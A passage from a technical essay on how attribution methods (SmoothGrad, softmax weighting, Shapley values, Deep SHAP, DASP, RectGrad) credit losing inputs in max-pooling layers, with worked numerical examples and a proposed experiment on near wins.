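| 1 | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
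| 5 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

After matching, the two kinds of noise give similar percentages for the near win, but at a margin of 5 the percentages differ by a factor of about 15. Both are tiny there, so the difference hardly matters for one loser, but it could affect the total credit of dozens of weak losers in a pool.

### SmoothGrad on a maximum

*SmoothGrad*, a popular attribution method, already averages gradients over noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that an image's gradient can fluctuate sharply under changes too small to see. Their method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the results.

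If we add the noise directly to a pool's inputs, SmoothGrad estimates each input's chance of winning. Smilkov and colleagues found little visible improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. With 50 copies and σ = 1, the 4 in pool A wins about 12 times, give or take 3. In pool C, the 4 almost certainly never wins, so it scores 0, the same as an input where the filter detected nothing. Softmax weights need no sampling, but sampling is hard to avoid with Gaussian noise because, as *Improved Performance of Stochastic Gradients with Gaussian Smoothing* (2023) points out, the expected maximum over a pooling window has no general formula.

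SmoothGrad adds its noise to the pixels, so the filter determines how much the noise changes the difference between the values in the pool. If a filter covers two pixels at a time, three neighbouring pixels a, b and c give the pool two values. With weights of (1, 1), the values are a + b and b + c. Pixel b affects both equally, so it cancels out of their difference, a − c. With weights of (1, −1), the values are a − b and b − c, and their difference, a − 2b + c, varies more. If the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 1, a value that trails by 1 before the noise is added wins 24% of the time with the first filter and 34% with the second.

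This is arguably an advantage over the margin, because noise in the pixels takes the filter's weights into account automatically.

### Softening only the backward pass

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, apply softmax weights to max-pooling layers to keep "near-winning" responses. Their method runs the network as usual, so pool A still outputs 5. It uses the softmax weights only on the backward pass, where it divides the signal among the pool's inputs in proportion to their weights. They justify this with the winning probabilities, arguing that if small changes to the image could make another input win, the explanation should include that input.

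Their experiments use a temperature of 0.3 for max-pooling, which corresponds to β = 3.33. At this setting, the 4 in pool A gets a weight of about 0.03, and a loser has to be within 0.3 of the winner to get a weight of 0.27.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, softening greatly improved on the plain gradient for the classifier ResNet50. Infidelity, the error in predicting how the score changes when the image changes, fell from 83.3 to 6.0. A measure of how much a slight change to the image alters the explanation fell from 0.95 to 0.12. The classifier VGG11 showed similar improvements. These results support softening in general, but Satkiewicz and colleagues also softened the ReLUs. ReLUs far outnumber max-pooling layers in these networks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from crediting losing inputs.

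### Choosing the scale

The softmax weights in pools A and C vary greatly with β.

| β | The 4 in pool A | The 4 in pool C | The 0 in pool A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 3.33 | 0.03 | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At β = 0.1, every input gets a large share and the near win hardly stands out. At β = 10, the near win disappears too. In principle, someone who knows β can recover the margin from the ratio of two weights at any setting, but a weight of 0.00005 is too small to see on a heatmap. The effect of a given β also depends on the feature map's arbitrary units. If we multiply pool A by 100, we must divide β by 100 to get the same weights. The proportional rule with a temperature doesn't have this problem, because raising values to a power and normalizing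 them is the same as applying softmax to their logarithms, and logarithms turn ratios into differences.

SmoothGrad's users also have to choose how much to smooth. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, but found that the best level depended on the image. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) cites later work in which SmoothGrad's explanations changed drastically with the noise variance.

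Some researchers set the scale from data. For most of their clustering models, Kauffmann and colleagues chose β so that the most likely cluster had an average probability of 0.9. *Learning Randomly Perturbed Structured Predictors for Direct Loss Minimization* (2020) goes further and learns the noise scale during training. That works for a predictor because the training data contain correct answers, which show whether the scale is too large or too small, but there are no correct credits from which to learn a pool's scale.

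A scale that fits the data well can still be too coarse for an explanation. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, study a model that scores how unusual an image is by taking a smooth minimum of its squared distances to the training images. They chose the scale that made held-out normal images most likely. But in images with many pixels, these distances tend to be similar, so the model behaves almost as if it measured the distance to the average training image, in which every training image has equal weight, however close it is to the image being scored. When the anomaly was a dotted line drawn across a digit, the explanation highlighted the whole digit along with the line.

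For max-pooling, a better basis would be the variation we expect in the inputs, such as camera noise or small movements of the object. We could photograph the same scene repeatedly and measure how much the gap between the winner and the runner-up varies. Measuring each input separately could be misleading because they may vary together. If two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 but a correlation of 0.9, because brighter light raises both, their gap has a standard deviation of only 0.45. An input that trails by 1 would then win 1.3% of the time, compared with 24% if the inputs were independent. Such correlations are likely because neighbouring inputs in a pool often share pixels. Satkiewicz and colleagues assume local independence when they motivate their softening. They use one temperature for all max-pooling layers, but suggest adapting it to individual layers or neurons in future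 work.

A user who measures the scale still has to decide what counts as close. The margin can be compared with camera noise to judge whether another photograph of the same scene might change the winner, or with variation across the whole dataset to judge whether it is small relative to the differences between images.

### Explaining a different function

The network computes a maximum, but the softmax weights are the gradient of the log-sum-exp function. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) defines the "explanation gap" between a network and a smoothed substitute as the squared distance between their gradients, summed over the data. For pool A with β = 1, the gradient of the maximum is (1, 0, 0) and that of log-sum-exp is (0.73, 0.27, 0.005), so the squared distance is about 0.15. For pool C it is about 0.0001.

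The gap is therefore largest when the contest is close. In a pool of two, it equals 2p², where p is the loser's weight, so giving the loser more weight always increases the gap. Smoothing can be defended on the grounds that its gradient has a different purpose, which is to describe what the network would do across a range of similar inputs. A critic who thinks losers deserve no credit will still see the gap as proof that smoothing distorts the explanation. The defence is convincing if the range is realistic, which again depends on the scale.

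Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap in whole networks by how much a method changes the amount of fine detail in the heatmap. In a small ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the measured detail by about 27%, the largest change among the seven methods compared. In a similar network trained with a smooth version of ReLU, it lowered the measured detail by only about 3%, because the plain gradient was already smooth.

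Log-sum-exp could replace max-pooling in the network itself, so that the softmax weights become the layer's true gradient. But swapping it into a trained network would change the predictions. With β = 1, a pool of 50 zeros would output 3.9 instead of 0. The network would have to be trained with the smooth function from the start, and we would then be explaining a different network.

### Softmax can also hide inputs

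A smooth function doesn't always give credit to close competitors. The softmax-weighted average of a pool's inputs is also a smooth approximation of the maximum, but with β = 1 the 4 has a gradient of 0.08 in pool A and −0.03 in pool C. The gradient is negative in pool C because raising the 4 shifts weight away from the 9, which lowers the average.

The same kind of competition occurs in language models. Their attention layers give each position in a text a score, turn the scores into softmax weights, and output a weighted average of the information at those positions. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a case where two positions have weights of 0.5 each and contain the same information. Lowering one score moves weight to the other position, and the output stays the same. Both scores therefore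 have a gradient of zero, although lowering them together would change the output. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this in every text they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 per text depending on the model and dataset.

To fix this, they recompute the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass only. This gives more weight to positions with different information, so the gradients no longer cancel. The resulting scores better matched the effect of removing the two largest attention scores together. The evidence that this improves explanations overall is weaker. Their full method includes two other changes, and leaving out the temperature change made little difference in many tests and improved the results in some. They also acknowledge that the effect of changing several scores together is the right thing to measure only if the change we care about would affect all of them.

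## Do the results for one pool hold in a whole network?

The results for one pool hold only partly in a whole network. An input that loses in one pool can win in another, and a pool's output can have no effect on the network's output or can lower it. Methods that pass credit back one layer at a time can also credit a losing input for an effect it couldn't have had. Four experiments from 2017 to 2019 compared attribution methods on trained networks. Only one changed the pooling rule while keeping the rest of the method fixed, and none measured cases where a losing input nearly won.

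### When a loser in one pool wins another

Suppose a feature map has the row (5, 4, 0), and a window two values wide moves along it one step at a time. The windows are (5, 4) and (4, 0), with outputs 5 and 4, which the next layer adds to get 9. The 4 narrowly loses the first window and wins the second. To see whether the 4's total credit depends on how narrowly it loses, we can raise the 5 to 9, as we did to get pool C.

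| Rule | Credit of the 4 in (5, 4, 0) | Credit of the 4 in (9, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley | 6 | 6 |
| Proportional | 6.22 | 6.77 |
| Softmax weights, β = 1 | 5.27 | 3.99 |

Most of the credit in each row comes from the second window, where the 4 is by far the largest input. Softmax weights still pass the margin test, but the signal is much weaker. When the winner's lead in the first window grows, the 4's credit from that window falls by about 96%, but its total credit falls by only 24%.

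The overlap also breaks the rule for reading the margin from Shapley values. The input 5 gets a credit of 3 and the input 4 gets a credit of 6, so the first credit minus the second is −3, while the margin is 1. A program could avoid this by storing the credits for each window separately, but a heatmap adds them up.

A pixel can feed both the winning and losing inputs of a pool, even when the pooling windows don't overlap. Two neighbouring positions of a 3 by 3 filter share six pixels. If one wins and the other loses, a winner-take-all rule can still give credit to those six, and only the losing input's other three pixels get none. After two layers of 3 by 3 filters, each position depends on 25 pixels and shares 20 of them with its neighbour. A winner-take-all heatmap can therefore look less patchy than the credits inside the pool, but the credit on the shared pixels comes from the winning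 input and doesn't show how close the losing input was to the maximum.

### When later layers ignore or subtract the output

If the network computes ReLU(p − 6), where p is pool A's output of 5, the final output is 0. It is also 0 for every subset of the pool's inputs, so their Shapley values are all zero. Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation also give the inputs no credit.

These zeros are correct as a division of the output, but they don't show that the 4 nearly won its pool, or how much each input must rise to change the final output. The 5 must rise by more than 1, the 4 by more than 2 and the 0 by more than 6. The 4's margin in its pool is only 1, so the margin alone understates the change needed.

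Averaging gradients over noise can detect these distances. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the pool's inputs, the average gradient is about 0.16 for the 5 and 0.02 for the 4. Without the ReLU, the 4's average gradient was 0.24.

A second pooling layer can have a similar effect. If p competes with an output of 8 from another pool, the 4 has to rise by more than 4 to change the final output. Winner-take-all gives the 4 no credit, while the Shapley value gives it 1.33, because the 4 would set the final output if the 5 and the 8 were both absent.

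If the final score is 10 − p, the 4's Shapley value becomes −2, as in the earlier example of a layer that subtracts the pool's output. The 4 is still a near winner, but raising it above 5 would lower the score. A heatmap that shows only positive credit would leave out the 4.

Overlap and negative weights together can reduce a losing input's credit to zero. If the next layer subtracts half of the second window's output from the first window's output, the earlier row (5, 4, 0) gives 5 − 2 = 3. The 4 gets 2 from the first window and −2 from the second, so its Shapley value is 0. The third input gets the same credit, although the filter detected nothing there.

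### Chaining credit through a threshold

To see how Deep SHAP's chaining of Shapley values can go wrong, consider a pool of two followed by a threshold:

y = ReLU(max(x₁, x₂) − 4.5)

The inputs are (5, 4) and the references are zero. The pool outputs 5, and its Shapley values are (3, 2). The ReLU then turns a change of 5 in the pool's output into a change of 0.5 in y, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5/5 = 0.1. Multiplying the Shapley values by 0.1 gives the inputs credits of (0.3, 0.2).

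The correct Shapley values for the whole function are (0.5, 0), but chaining gave the 4 two fifths of the credit. The 5 alone gives y = 0.5, the 4 alone gives y = 0, and both together give y = 0.5. Whichever input is added first, the 5 therefore adds 0.5 and the 4 adds nothing.

The size of the error depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Shapley values of the whole function | Chained Shapley values | Chained winner-take-all |
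|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (5, 0) |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.8) | (2, 0) |
| 4.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Using Shapley values inside the pool therefore does not guarantee a result closer to the network's Shapley values. For these inputs, it is more accurate than winner-take-all when the threshold is below about 3.33, and less accurate when the threshold is between about 3.33 and 5.

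Chaining can also give a losing input more credit when it loses by more. If the winner rises from 5 to 9 and the threshold stays at 4.5, y rises to 4.5 and the multiplier rises to 0.5. The 4's chained credit then rises from 0.2 to 1, even though its credit inside the pool stays at 2 and its correct credit stays at 0.

When a later layer saturates, chaining gives the losing input too little credit instead of too much. If the network caps the pool's output at 3, either input alone reaches the cap, so the correct Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5). Chaining gives (1.8, 1.2).

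The people who developed these methods know this. Lundberg and Lee label the last step of Deep SHAP a linear approximation. Chen and colleagues, who extended the method in 2021, prove that chained credits add up to the change in the output at every stage, but show that the credits equal the Shapley values only for a series of linear models. Checking the total won't reveal the error, because (0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0) both sum to 0.5.

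The chained credits are more useful for identifying near wins, though. The multiplier scales both of the pool's credits equally, so the difference between them is still 20% of their total, which is the relative margin. The correct values, (0.5, 0), are a better measure of what each input contributed to y, but they don't show how close the losing input came to winning.

### How large is the error in a trained network?

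Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, point out that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for Shapley values. Their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), avoids chaining credits. It treats the k pixels that are switched on as a random set, approximates each sum in the first layer by a normal distribution, and passes the mean and variance forward through the network, once with the pixel of interest and once without. The difference between the two expected outputs, averaged over different values of k, estimates that pixel's Shapley value.

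At a max-pooling layer, DASP calculates the mean and variance of the larger of two independent normal variables, then treats that maximum as normal too. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that inputs inside a network aren't really independent. This could matter for pools, because neighbouring inputs share pixels. The expected maximum of two standard normal variables is 0.56 if they are independent but only 0.18 if their correlation is 0.9. Some of this error should cancel, because DASP subtracts one expected output from another.

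Ancona and colleagues tested DASP on LeNet-5, a digit classifier with two max-pooling layers. For 50 test images, they estimated the Shapley values of all 784 pixels by random sampling, which took 6 million network evaluations and about four hours. They measured how far each method's scores were from these values, in size and in ranking. DASP came closer than integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and removing one pixel at a time. Random sampling needed many more network evaluations than DASP to get equally close.

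This experiment compares approximations with a sensible standard in a network that has max-pooling, but it doesn't isolate the pooling rule, because the methods also treat the other layers differently. Ancona and colleagues left out DeepSHAP because it is equivalent to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule when the reference is a single zero image, so the experiment didn't test the proposal to use Shapley values inside each pool. Testing it would take one more comparison that changes only the pooling rule and keeps the sampled values as the standard.

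### Three more experiments and the pooling rule

Lundberg and Lee tested whether attribution methods can find the pixels that make a handwritten 8 look different from a 3. They masked the 20% of pixels that each method chose and measured how far the classifier's log-odds moved toward 3, over 20 random images. Methods that estimate Shapley values more closely did better. But the network had two convolutional layers and two dense layers, with no pooling layer between them, so the experiment did not test how the methods handle maxima. Their claim to have addressed DeepLIFT's problem with max-pooling rests on the story of the three men in the quiz.

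The comparison also wasn't entirely equal, because the two versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalized version of the last linear layer, while SHAP and LIME explained the model's output.

Montavon and colleagues tested continuity by moving a handwritten 2 from left to right across a trained classifier's input. At each step they added up the credit in each quarter of the image. The classifier's score changed little, but the credits from the squared gradient and from gradient times input varied strongly, while those from relevance propagation changed fairly smoothly.

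At most, this is a tie test for a whole network, and the methods differed in how they treated every layer. Montavon and colleagues don't specify whether the network used max-pooling. Adding up credit over quarters of the image would also hide much of what happens in a pool. The winner and the runner-up are usually close enough to fall in the same quarter, and a jump in credit from one to the other would then leave that quarter's total unchanged.

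More generally, masking tests are limited because they use only the order of the credits. On pool A, we remove the 5 first and the 4 second whether we use the Shapley credits (3, 2, 0), the proportional credits (2.78, 2.22, 0) or the softmax credits (3.64, 1.34, 0.02). The output falls from 5 to 4 to 0 each time, so the three rules get the same result. The order is also the same in pool C. A rule can therefore score worse for treating the 4 and the 0 alike, but it can't score better for showing that the 4 was closer to the maximum in pool A than in pool C.

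The experiment in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to isolating the pooling rule. The paper's method, RectGrad, multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient that reaches it and blocks the gradient wherever the product is below a threshold. The resulting heatmaps tend to be rough, so Kim and colleagues offer an option that divides the gradient at each max-pooling layer in proportion to the inputs, and they show results with and without it.

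To test for noise, they replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. They trained a classifier with two max-pooling layers on these images and added up the absolute values of the credit inside the patch. The patch couldn't help the classifier tell the images apart, so a good method should give it almost no credit. RectGrad with the proportional option gave it the least, and ordinary RectGrad and DeepLIFT also did well.

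This is mild evidence that credit can be shared with losing inputs without spreading to noise. But the option divides the gradient, not the credit, so it can lower the total credit. In a pool of (3, 1, 1, 1) where the gradient of the output is 1, the inputs get gradients of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Multiplying these by the inputs gives credits that sum to 2 instead of 3. Some of the reduction in the patch could therefore come from lower credit everywhere. Kim and colleagues also tested RectGrad by removing pixels and retraining the classifier, but they don't list the proportional option separately in that test.

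Dividing the gradient has an unexpected benefit for near wins. In pool A, the 4 gets a gradient of 4/9, and its activation times its gradient is 1.78. In pool C, its gradient is 4/13 and the product is 1.23. This version of the proportional rule therefore passes the margin test that the usual version fails, but it loses completeness. With a threshold of 1.5, RectGrad would keep the 4 in pool A and block it in pool C. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this effect. The threshold would also bring back a sudden jump as the product crossed 1.5.

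The 2025 experiments by Satkiewicz and colleagues don't isolate the pooling rule either, since they softened the ReLUs too.

### A direct test of near wins

A direct test would raise a losing input until it overtakes the winner, and measure how far it had to rise and how much the network's output changed. We could then compare both measurements with the credit that the input received. The small networks above show why both are needed. Here, p is again the output of pool A, and we raise the 4.

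| Network's output | Rise needed to change the output | Effect of raising the 4 to 7 | Shapley value of the 4 | Chained Shapley value of the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | more than 1 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(p − 4.5) | more than 1 | +2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ReLU(p − 6) | more than 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 − p | more than 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| p, capped at 3 | no rise is enough | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In the second network, the 4 gets little or no credit, although raising it by just over 1 is enough to change the output. In the last network, it gets substantial credit, although raising it never changes the output. The Shapley value is a poor guide to near wins in both cases, whether we compute it for the whole network or chain it through the layers.

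In a trained network, the test would cover many pools and images. We would compute each loser's credit under several pooling rules, keeping the rules for all other layers fixed. We would then measure the rank correlation of each rule's credits with the rise needed and, separately, with the effect on the output. A rule could correlate well with the rise needed but poorly with the effect on the output. Softmax weights, for example, depend on the margin but not on what later layers do with the result.

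If pooling windows overlap, raising a value changes every pool that contains it, so an experimenter studying one pool has to raise only the copy that enters that pool. Raising a value inside the network may also produce a combination of values that no image could. Changing the pixels instead avoids this problem, but it can also change the winning value, and then the test measures the filter's weights as well as the margin between winner and loser.

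Much of the test's outcome can be predicted without running it. Just after the loser overtakes the winner, the output changes at the rate given by the gradient at the pool's output. Together with the margin, this rate correctly predicts an effect of (7 − 5) × 1 = 2 in the first two networks, −2 in the fourth and 0 in the last. In the third network it predicts 0, but the true effect is 1 because the rise is large enough to switch on a later ReLU. Running the test would show how often such switches happen in practice.

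None of the four experiments did this. They masked, replaced or shifted pixels, and never raised a losing value to see what would follow.

The results would be easiest to interpret in a model where a single maximum decides most of the output. For example, a classifier for microscope slides might score every patch of tissue and report only the highest score. If two patches score 5 and 4, a pathologist would probably want to look at both. Such a model may also have few layers after the maximum to affect how credit is assigned. The DNA network from the first DeepLIFT paper, with its pools of 50 positions, is fairly close to this design.
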